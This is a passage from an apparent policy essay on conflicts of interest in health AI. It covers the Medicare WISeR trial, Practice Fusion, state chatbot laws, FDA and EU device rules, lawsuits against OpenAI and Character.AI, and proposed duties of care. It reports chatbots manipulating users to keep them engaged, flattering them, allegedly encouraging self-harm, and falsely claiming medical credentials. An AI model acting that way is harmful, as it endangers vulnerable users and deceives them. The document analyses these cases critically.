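The company would earn $855 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes this doesn't reward denial, because companies do best by getting each decision right the first time. Several safeguards support that view. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a reviewing clinician, and the company pays for each new review. It receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses that payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS audits decisions and can reduce payments or remove a company from the trial.

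Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 patients, and 60 of them get the decision reversed. The company would earn $34,200 from the other 40. If audits caught the errors and cut the adjustment from 0.95 to 0.90, the company would lose $45 on every paid refusal. On 1,000 paid refusals it would lose $45,000, more than it earned from the wrongful ones. If the adjustment fell only to 0.94, it would lose $9,000, less than it earned from them. The safeguards therefore depend on how many errors CMS finds and how heavily it penalises them. They also depend on patients and doctors persisting, and a person in pain may give up. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records of the trial, adds that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them.

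Few results are available so far. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in one state, over a short period, the approval rate reached 84% after physicians reviewed the requests that had initially failed. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90%, though they cover different treatments. The physicians evidently approved some of the requests they reviewed, which is reassuring about their review but less so about the initial decisions. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the remaining refusals were wrong.

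Health Care Uncovered, a newsletter critical of the trial, also reports delays in *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, including waits of weeks in Arizona and a request portal in Ohio that didn't work for months. It adds that CMS took action against one of the companies, and that more than 60 members of Congress asked the agency to end the trial by December 31, 2026. A broken portal looks more like a rushed launch than an attempt to profit from refusals, but patients still had to wait. The trial's overall effect may be small. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest impact in the first year, because the treatments account for little of Medicare's outpatient spending and relatively few patients use them.

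### When refusing treatment is good care

Saving money and helping patients often go together. In a 2002 trial, Moseley and colleagues gave some patients a common keyhole operation for knee arthritis and others only the skin incisions. The real operation relieved pain no better than the sham. A reviewer who refuses to approve that operation spares the patient the risks of surgery, and a surgeon who earns a fee for it isn't a neutral judge either. The duty not to harm patients sometimes requires a refusal, and a careful reviewer may protect people whom fee-for-service medicine would overtreat.

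This is a good defence of reviewing treatment, but it doesn't justify paying the reviewer only for refusals. Medicare could pay a flat fee per review, plus a bonus for accuracy that falls equally for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. It could also tie payment to outcomes, such as patients' pain and mobility six months later, whichever way the decision went. Outcomes take time to measure and depend on much besides the decision, so a company might prefer a flat fee. Medicare can also cut waste without a reviewer. Think Global Health's *AI driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans* reports that a separate measure should cut Medicare's spending on skin substitutes by 90% and save nearly $20 billion a year.

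Similar changes could work for the other tools. A hospital could pay a scribe company by the hours it saves doctors, with no bonus for extra billing. A dental company could advertise how many fillings its program has helped patients avoid.

### What a clinician can do

Clinicians remain responsible for the decisions they make with a vendor's tool. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, points out that every AI-written note carries the clinician's signature, and that lawyers and auditors have begun to read these notes closely. Before signing, a doctor can delete any diagnosis they didn't make or wouldn't act on.

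It helps to ask who paid for a tool and what its maker earns when a clinician accepts a suggestion. An honest answer to either question would have exposed the Practice Fusion scheme. After that case, Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020) advised companies to define marketing staff's role, if any, in designing clinical functions, to avoid judging those functions by sales, and to have independent reviewers check them. A hospital can require these safeguards in its contracts. Estiri suggests that institutions also ask whether they can test a vendor's claims on their own patients, and what result would make them stop using the product.

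Many clinicians use whatever software their employer buys, and few have time to investigate it between patients. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years, learned of the opioid deal from the news. But doctors who didn't know about the payment could still have noticed that the menu didn't follow the new opioid guidelines and chosen physical therapy instead.

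Clinicians can override a tool more easily if they treat its output as one opinion. Moezzi and Hofmann advise dentists to tell patients that AI can miss problems and can also flag too many, to include watching and waiting among the options, and to invite a second opinion. When an insurer's system refuses a treatment the patient needs, the clinician can resubmit the request, ask to speak to a reviewer and help the patient appeal. Under WISeR, the company also loses its payment when a challenge succeeds, which slightly weakens its incentive to refuse the next patient.

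Doctors who report a bad suggestion, as well as overriding it, may protect patients other than their own. A busy doctor who found the menu in Practice Fusion's pain alert odd might have ignored it and moved on. If several had reported it to their clinic's safety lead or a regulator, someone could have compared opioid prescriptions before and after July 2016 and asked the company why the alert existed.

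## Laws, regulators and lawsuits

Prosecutors could act against Practice Fusion because American law already made it a crime to pay for influence over treatment that federal health programmes cover. No comparable law stops a chatbot company from earning more when a lonely person keeps talking. American states have begun to write rules for chatbots, and families and attorneys general have sued under older laws. Most of the new rules govern what a company calls its product or what it must tell users, and only a few limit how it makes money from users.

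| Law | Main rule for companies | Does it limit how they earn money? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | They may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | Partly, because it removes a product they could sell |
| Nevada, 2025 | They may not offer AI programmed to provide mental health care, or claim that AI can provide it | Partly, for the same reason |
| California AB 489, 2025 | They may not suggest that a licensed clinician is giving the advice | No |
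| California SB 243, 2025 | They need a plan for suicidal users and must remind minors to take breaks | No |
| New York, 2025 | They need a plan for suicidal users and must remind everyone that the chatbot is not human | No |
| Washington State, 2026 | They may not use manipulative techniques to keep minors attached | Yes, for minors |
| China, 2026 | They may not aim to make users dependent | Yes |
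| Utah HB 452, 2025 | Mental health chatbots may not sell users' data or use their messages to target adverts | Yes |

### Who may offer therapy

An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments or draft notes, but may not let it conduct the therapeutic conversation or use an AI-written treatment plan without reviewing it. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

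Because of that exemption, a company can lose the Illinois market by being candid about what its product is for. The maker of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, stopped offering it in the state. ChatGPT stayed available because it doesn't call itself therapy, though many people use it that way. Someone in Chicago who has panic attacks can still discuss them with a general-purpose chatbot but not with one designed for the task. Supporters of the law can fairly reply that no regulator had confirmed Ash was safe either. The state's social workers' association backed the bill, and its members gain when the state removes a cheaper competitor. That interest doesn't make the law wrong, because licensing also protects patients.

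California has long forbidden people without a licence to call themselves doctors. Since January 2026, AB 489 has applied the same rule to AI products, covering their advertising and what the chatbot tells users. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots in which 59% took on the role of a medical expert, often with a title such as "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name. The rule restricts the title but not the advice, so a chatbot called "Dr Maya, psychiatrist" would break it, but could give the same opinion about an antidepressant if it were renamed "Maya".

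### Limits on companion design

California's SB 243 and New York's law both require companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires apps to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the company knows to be minors. An injured user can sue under SB 243 for at least $1,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's law.

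A crisis referral could save a life, and it costs the company little. The reminders probably do less. Even Character.AI's typical active user, who spends about two hours a day on it, would finish before the first reminder appeared at three hours. SB 243 as passed covers warnings and emergencies. An earlier draft would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part.

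Washington State went further in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. For minors, it bans "manipulative engagement techniques", such as simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, or praising the user excessively to prolong use. This would cover several of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found when they audited companion apps. It might not cover the most effective one, the "one more thing" hook, because that reply simulates no distress. The ban doesn't protect adults, who may be just as lonely. Oregon passed a similar law in the same year as Washington.

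China's rules on human-like AI apply to adults too. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required companion apps to let users leave easily and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Banning a design goal targets the incentive directly, but a regulator has to find out what the goal was, and a company that judges each release by retention can say it was aiming for quality. The rules also give the Chinese state more control over what people discuss with their chatbots, so other governments may not want to adopt them in full.

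### Utah's rule on adverts and data

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, comes closest to how medicine handles conflicts of interest, because it bans some ways of making money as well as requiring disclosure. A mental health chatbot may carry an advert only if it labels the advert and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use people's messages to decide whether to show an advert or which product to promote, and it generally may not sell or share those messages or users' identifiable health information.

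Suppose a woman tells such a chatbot that she hasn't been able to sleep since her divorce. The company could show her a labelled mattress advert that it shows to everyone, but it could not choose an advert for her based on her insomnia. This restriction removes most of the commercial value of her disclosure, so the company has less reason to encourage her to disclose more.

The law's main weakness is its scope. It covers only chatbots that their makers present as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. ChatGPT probably falls outside it most of the time, so a user who describes insomnia there has only OpenAI's own advertising policy for protection. The maximum administrative fine is also low, at $2,500 per violation, although violations could add up quickly across thousands of conversations.

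### Whether Congress will override the states

Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one national rule than a different one in each state, and some of the state laws conflict in their details. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to replace many of them with a national standard. Congress has not passed such a law, and an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself.

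The order would spare state laws that protect children. If Congress followed that plan, Washington's rule for minors would be more likely to survive than Illinois's rule on therapy or Utah's on adverts, which mostly protect adults. States could still argue that they were regulating a health profession, which they have done for more than a century, and that a company can't escape a licensing law by using software. The outcome would depend on how Congress worded the override.

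### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In American law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. A company that advertises a chatbot to "treat depression" therefore has to show the FDA that the chatbot is reasonably safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials, detailed records and a system for tracking faults. If it instead offers the same chatbot to "help you manage everyday stress", it can usually call the chatbot a wellness product and avoid the review. OpenAI avoids the review by selling ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool.

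This puts the burden on the company that claims a health benefit, even if people in the same distress use both products. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, notes that companies can escape the rules on therapy by describing their products as coaching, support or life advice. It also quotes a New York Times article's conclusion that most companies must "choose between seeking F.D.A. approval and staying relevant," because unregulated rivals release new versions every week. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health chatbots, the agency had not authorised any that used generative AI.

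The chatbot Woebot seems to be the clearest example of a product that closed because of regulation. Its maker launched it in 2017 with a small trial, in which students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than students who read an e-book. Clinicians helped write its replies in advance, so it could not improvise dangerous advice as a language model can. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression a designation meant to speed up review, but the company never got authorisation to sell that version. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that the agency had not worked out how to regulate the newer language models that Woebot wanted to use.

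Darcy had an interest in blaming the regulator, and other things had gone wrong. People who had tried ChatGPT may have found Woebot's scripted conversations stiff. Health insurers have been slow to pay for treatment by app. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for three such products and still went bankrupt in 2023, so authorisation wouldn't necessarily have saved Woebot. Woebot had run its app for eight years without authorisation, and the heaviest costs came from wanting to call it a treatment.

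Woebot's closure is therefore modest evidence that device law drives out careful companies, and better evidence that it rewards them little for their care. If a company runs a trial and finds that its chatbot relieves depression, it can profit from the result mainly by making claims that would trigger FDA review. A company that never runs the trial can keep selling its chatbot as "support". Abolishing the review would make things worse, because any company could then promise a treatment without evidence. The FDA could instead offer a cheaper route for low-risk products with good trials, or look more closely at general-purpose chatbots whose makers promote them for health.

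### The European Union's two approaches

Whether a product counts as a medical device under European law also depends on its intended purpose. Marsfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when it holds an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to press down a tongue. They also work through the design of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke at home. Small design changes can move the chatbot from one legal category to another, and the checks become stricter as the possible harm grows.

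| What the software is for | European class | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation, with no medical purpose | Not a device | No one, under device law |
| A medical purpose outside the higher classes | I | The maker |
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | An outside body reviews some documents |
| The same, where an error could cause serious deterioration | IIb | An outside body reviews more and audits the maker |
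| The same, where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | III | An outside body reviews and audits everything |

A chatbot that explains what a stroke is would probably fall outside the European device classes. If it used the patient's own records to suggest a change of medicine, it would probably count as a device in one of the higher classes. The developer may then remove the personal advice to avoid the cost, even if patients would benefit most from it. Patients may instead ask ChatGPT, which gives personal answers and has no European class. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 chatbots, none of which had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators as of September 2024.

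The European Union's AI Act partly fills this gap, because its ban on harmful manipulation applies whatever the product's purpose. Since February 2025 it has been illegal to sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
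3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These conditions are hard to meet. A companion chatbot's plea not to leave looks manipulative, but keeping the user for an extra minute or so isn't significant harm in itself. A regulator would have a better case if repeated pleas had made someone ill, but it would have to prove that they were the cause. Flattery that emerges from training on user ratings is a different problem, because the company may not have used any technique on purpose. The Act covers effects as well as aims, which helps a regulator, but the company could still rely on the word "purposefully"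 in its defence.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but has no special power over chatbots. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A company would argue that anyone can avoid an upsetting chatbot by closing the app. That argument is reasonable for most adults but weak for a child or someone whose attachment to the chatbot has become hard to break.

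On September 11, 2025, the commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. These questions directly concern the conflict between revenue and users' welfare. However, the orders were for a study, which doesn't require the commission to accuse anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, but the commission can't use a study to fine them or make them change a product.

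The commission's 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are more serious. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. Such an investigation can end in a lawsuit or a settlement with binding terms, though neither demand is a finding of wrongdoing. The commission could also obtain records of A/B tests, which outside researchers cannot see.

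### Suing over a defective design

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence, cut short the model's safety testing and, to keep users engaged, weakened its rules for conversations about suicide.

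OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he was at risk of suicide before he began using the chatbot. His parents' lawyer objected that the company was blaming a child for using the product as it was built.

Design-defect claims suit this conflict well. One California test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. If the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to justify the design, and the family need not prove carelessness. A safer version that the company had already built would be powerful evidence. If OpenAI's records showed that it had rejected a less flattering model because users returned to it less often, a jury could compare the two models. The family would still have to connect the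 design to the death, and suicide almost always has several causes.

Such cases also depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Companies have argued that its replies are speech, which the American constitution protects. An early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product claims that concerned the app's design. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling and other judges are free to disagree.

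### Misleading marketing and unlicensed advice

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that all eight allege the company presented ChatGPT as safer than it was. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical guidance, encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and created unhealthy emotional dependence. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong use, including by minors. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it keeps strengthening them.

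A state that sues over marketing generally has to show that the company's claims were misleading, not that a chatbot caused someone's death. It can do this with the advertising and internal test results. But a company can avoid many such suits by promising less. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as safe for vulnerable people and changed nothing else, it would be harder to accuse of deception, and those people would be no safer. Arizona's challenge to the design is therefore more relevant to patients than the claims about advertising.

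Another legal theory treats a chatbot's health advice as practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a Californian lawsuit from October 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice, and is likely to use this in its defence, though the disclaimer would be more convincing if the chatbot also behaved consistently with it.

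Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, filed on May 1, 2026 (Akin, *Pennsylvania Files Suit Against Generative AI-Based Medical Chatbot Developer*, 2026), involves a more blatant claim to be a doctor. According to Fortune (2026), a state investigator searched the app for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including a "doctor of psychiatry". When the investigator described feeling sad and empty, the chatbot allegedly mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also allegedly claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number (Michigan Public, 2026). Character.AI has answered similar complaints by saying that its characters are fictional and its chats carry disclaimers. In June 2025, consumer groups told regulators that the disclaimers were small and vague.

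Courts will have to decide where general information ends and the practice of medicine begins. A website that lists the symptoms of depression isn't practising medicine, but a person who claims to be a psychiatrist, assesses a stranger and discusses medication is. ChatGPT often falls between the two, since it may assess someone in detail while telling them that it isn't a doctor. A broad ruling against it could stop it from explaining a blood test to someone who can't afford an appointment.

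### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) focuses on the commercial motive, alleging that the company designed its characters to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and deliberately prioritised rapid growth and future profits over safety. It also alleges that characters calling themselves "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice.

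As evidence of what the founders knew, the complaint cites their earlier work at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had decided not to release to the public because of safety concerns. It quotes Shazeer as saying in 2023 that the new company should "launch as fast as we can." Many founders of harmless companies have said much the same, so the remark shows that speed mattered to him but not that he expected children to come to harm.

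Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company as calling this an extraordinary step, and in many respects "more conservative than our peers." Kentucky replies that a child could still get in by entering a false date of birth. The change came after Garcia and other parents had sued, so the threat of liability may have helped bring it about before any court reached a verdict. The company otherwise had little commercial reason to give up a large group of enthusiastic users.

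### What a bankrupt company can pay

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families who accused the platform of contributing to young people's self-harm or suicide. They did not disclose the terms, so other companies can't tell how much the conduct cost. The families avoided years of litigation, but the public learned little about the company's internal decisions.

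Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it unable to support the business in its present form. It had been losing money on computing long before, so the lawsuits probably hastened the failure more than they caused it. Legal pressure may also have pushed the company towards other sources of revenue. 404 Media attributes changes to the app, including filters, age checks and many more adverts, to both unworkable finances and tighter regulation.

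Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. On December 2 the company named the winners of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new firm called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. The bids total about $52 million, and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid from that first. Families with unpaid claims would generally have to share what remains with other creditors.

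The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers pay more when they don't inherit old lawsuits, which leaves more money for creditors. The new owner would be responsible for what the chatbots do after the sale, but generally not for what they did before. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually still seek orders that protect the public, though they can't simply collect a fine. The founders did not file for bankruptcy themselves, so Kentucky's claims against them may matter more than its claims against the company.

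Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. A hypothetical chatbot company has $50 million in assets and a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $6 million safeguard would halve that chance.

| | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $6 million? |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone affected | 10% of $500 million = $50 million | Yes |
| For the company's owners | 10% of $50 million = $5 million | No |

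The owners of a small company can't lose more than the company has, so they ignore most of the harm it causes. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore deter Google or Meta, which could pay a very large judgment, more than it deters a small companion app that is already losing money. Some American states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance partly because of this problem, and a similar rule for chatbot companies would also give insurers a reason to inspect the chatbots.

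In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google made a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to a 2024 report in the Wall Street Journal, and investors reportedly sold their shares as part of the deal. People who had profited from the app's rapid growth could therefore have been paid before the company faced any claim over a child's death, and they would lose little if it later went bankrupt.

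### Selling the conversations

The bankruptcy also put users' conversations up for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale covering more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The records included chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, along with risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to some users. The states said the deal would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

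Users had reason to expect their conversations to stay private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a test by consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything shared would stay "just between you and me." The company's staff may not have written that line, but a person in distress would have no way of knowing that the therapist was a character and the promise was part of the role.

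Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform, that chats have to move with it so users can keep their accounts, and that under-18 accounts are now excluded. Excluding those accounts is a real concession to the states, but it does not protect an adult who described an eating disorder in a chat. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whose statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

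A retiring doctor can sell a practice along with its patients' records, but American health privacy law generally allows this only if the buyer is, or will become, bound by the same confidentiality rules. The bankruptcy court could attach a similar condition to the Character.AI sale at its hearing on December 7 and 8.

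## Proposals to give developers duties of loyalty and care

A court can attach conditions to one sale of data, and a statute can ban one kind of advert, but a company that changes its chatbot every few weeks may soon find a way to earn money that neither covers. Some reformers therefore want developers to owe users general duties that still apply when the product changes. The table orders the main proposals by how much they would constrain a company's decisions.

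| Proposal | What it asks of the company | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safeguards | Protections of its own choosing | Mostly the company itself |
| Independent testing | Access for outside testers, and sometimes a pass before release | A government agency, if the tests are compulsory |
| Duty of care | Reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Courts and attorneys general |
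| Licensing | Permission to give clinical care, which it can lose | A licensing board |
| Fiduciary duty of loyalty | Users' interests before its own | Courts, and any regulator the law names |

### Safeguards that companies choose

In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions. A month later it added parental controls, which can alert a parent if a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress. In October it appointed eight outside experts to advise it on well-being, though OpenAI still makes the decisions. It also changed its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, to discourage replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Character.AI notifies users who have spent an hour on its app, and Anthropic says in its written principles for Claude that the model should be engaging only in the way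 a trusted friend is.

Some of these measures cost a company more than others. A reminder that users can dismiss with one tap probably reduces usage very little. If a chatbot encourages a lonely woman to phone her sister, she may spend an hour less talking to it that evening, which reduces the company's revenue if the chatbot is funded by adverts.

When a safeguard does reduce usage, a company keeps it mainly because managers believe in it or fear a scandal. In its account of its April 2025 update, OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. In October, the same month as the "Code Orange" message about slow growth, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. This was an improvement, but OpenAI writes the test, sets the pass mark and can change both.

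Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments that don't suit their business. It cites a finding that large AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments weren't specifically about health, so the figure is weak evidence about break reminders. Its point about competition is stronger. Even if the large companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so a careful company could gain from a rule that also binds its rivals.

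### Letting outsiders test

Torney (2025) told a Senate committee how Common Sense Media and a Stanford Medicine laboratory had tested chatbots using accounts modelled on teenagers. In written answers after the hearing, Torney (2025) asked for legal protection for non-profit and academic researchers who do such testing responsibly. A researcher who poses as a teenager may break a company's terms of use, and the company being criticised then decides whether to enforce them.

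The American Psychological Association has launched a "digital badge" programme that rates products' scientific backing and privacy protections, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. A badge can steer patients towards better products, but developers can still sell bad apps without one. MacKenzie's *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* describes a report calling for federal agencies to develop national safety tests for chatbots used by minors. According to the report, existing and proposed safeguards mostly rely on age limits and parental controls, and few make the underlying model safer.

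A model bill for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), would block a chatbot's release until it passed an independent evaluation. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has tried to keep the testers free of conflicts of interest:

1. The state sets the standards, with advice from licensed mental health professionals and other experts.
2. It keeps a list of at least five evaluators and assigns one that has no financial ties to the company.
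3. The company pays a fee into a state fund, and the fund pays the evaluator.
4. The evaluator poses as a child in long conversations and tries to get round the safeguards.
5. The state makes the report public, and a different evaluator takes over after at most two rounds.

The company would need a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change, including to the model or its safety filters. This requirement would cover an update like OpenAI's in April 2025. It could also delay repairs, because the bill makes no exception for urgently needed filters.

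### A duty of care towards minors

On November 30, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress impose a duty of care on companies that make chatbots. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when designing, developing and operating chatbots. They would have to show reasonable care by testing for those harms and publishing the results, but would not need permission to release a chatbot.

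Suppose a companion app's testers pose as a lonely 14-year-old who says she has to go to dinner, and the chatbot replies that it will be sad without her. The company can no longer call the risk unforeseeable. If it releases the chatbot unchanged and a girl becomes so attached that she stops eating with her family, the published test is evidence against the company. Without a duty to test, a company may be legally safer if it doesn't test at all. The proposed duty would remove that advantage, provided the company can't choose only the tests it expects to pass.

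The Future of Life Institute's bill contains a more demanding duty of care. Companies would have to put minors' safety above engagement and revenue, and could not optimise the chatbots they offer minors for agreeability or session length. These rules come close to a duty of loyalty. The bill would also make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care and no safer design existed. That would give the company a strong reason to keep its chatbot out of difficult conversations altogether.

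Nonnecke (2026), of Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that two bills in Congress already contain such a duty. In answer to two objections, Nonnecke says that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries, and that a standard of reasonable care would require less of a small company than of a large one. The second answer is fair, although a start-up can't be sure in advance what a court will find reasonable. The comparison with cars is less exact, because a crash test shows the damage at once, while a chatbot may harm someone over months and alongside other causes. But Nonnecke credits the government's five-star crash ratings with making manufacturers compete on safety, and published chatbot tests might do the same.

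ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that children need protection but objects to age checks and vague definitions of "harm". ITIF is a think tank whose supporters include technology companies. Doctors also work under a vague standard, but more than a century of court cases has clarified what it requires. Until chatbot companies have similar cases to guide them, a cautious company may refuse to let its chatbot discuss eating disorders with any teenager, including those who have told nobody else about their disorder.

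A law's definitions also determine which companies it binds. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

### What psychologists and doctors have asked for

The American Psychological Association (2025) warned in a health advisory that most of the chatbots and wellness apps people use for mental health were not designed for treatment. It said that protecting users requires action from developers, policymakers, and users themselves. An earlier advisory asked developers to protect adolescents from manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships, according to Wellesley Centers for Women's *Talking to AI*. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist who testified to the Senate, called for measuring AI's success by human well-being and safety. Such a measure would change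 commercial incentives only if it changed which version of a chatbot a company released.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to congressional leaders on AI and digital health on April 22, 2026 (date from Medical Economics). According to *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, the AMA wants to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review, and to discourage or ban advertising inside mental health chatbots. It also wants companies to report harmful events, as drug companies must do with serious side effects.

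The association also wants regulators to classify a chatbot by what it does, regardless of what its maker says it is for, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*. A company could not then avoid review by calling a treatment "support".

Doctors, like the social workers who backed Illinois's therapy law, would gain from limits on a competitor. The requests about advertising and harmful events would do little for doctors' incomes, so self-interest is a less likely motive for them.

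### Licensing an AI

Other proposals would give AI some of a clinician's legal powers. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, lists a bill in Congress on letting AI prescribe drugs if the FDA has approved it, and a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, for an autonomous AI provider. In Utah, a pilot project already lets the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions independently. Tyroch, a physician, asked the American Medical Association to oppose independent licences for AI. The association has since adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

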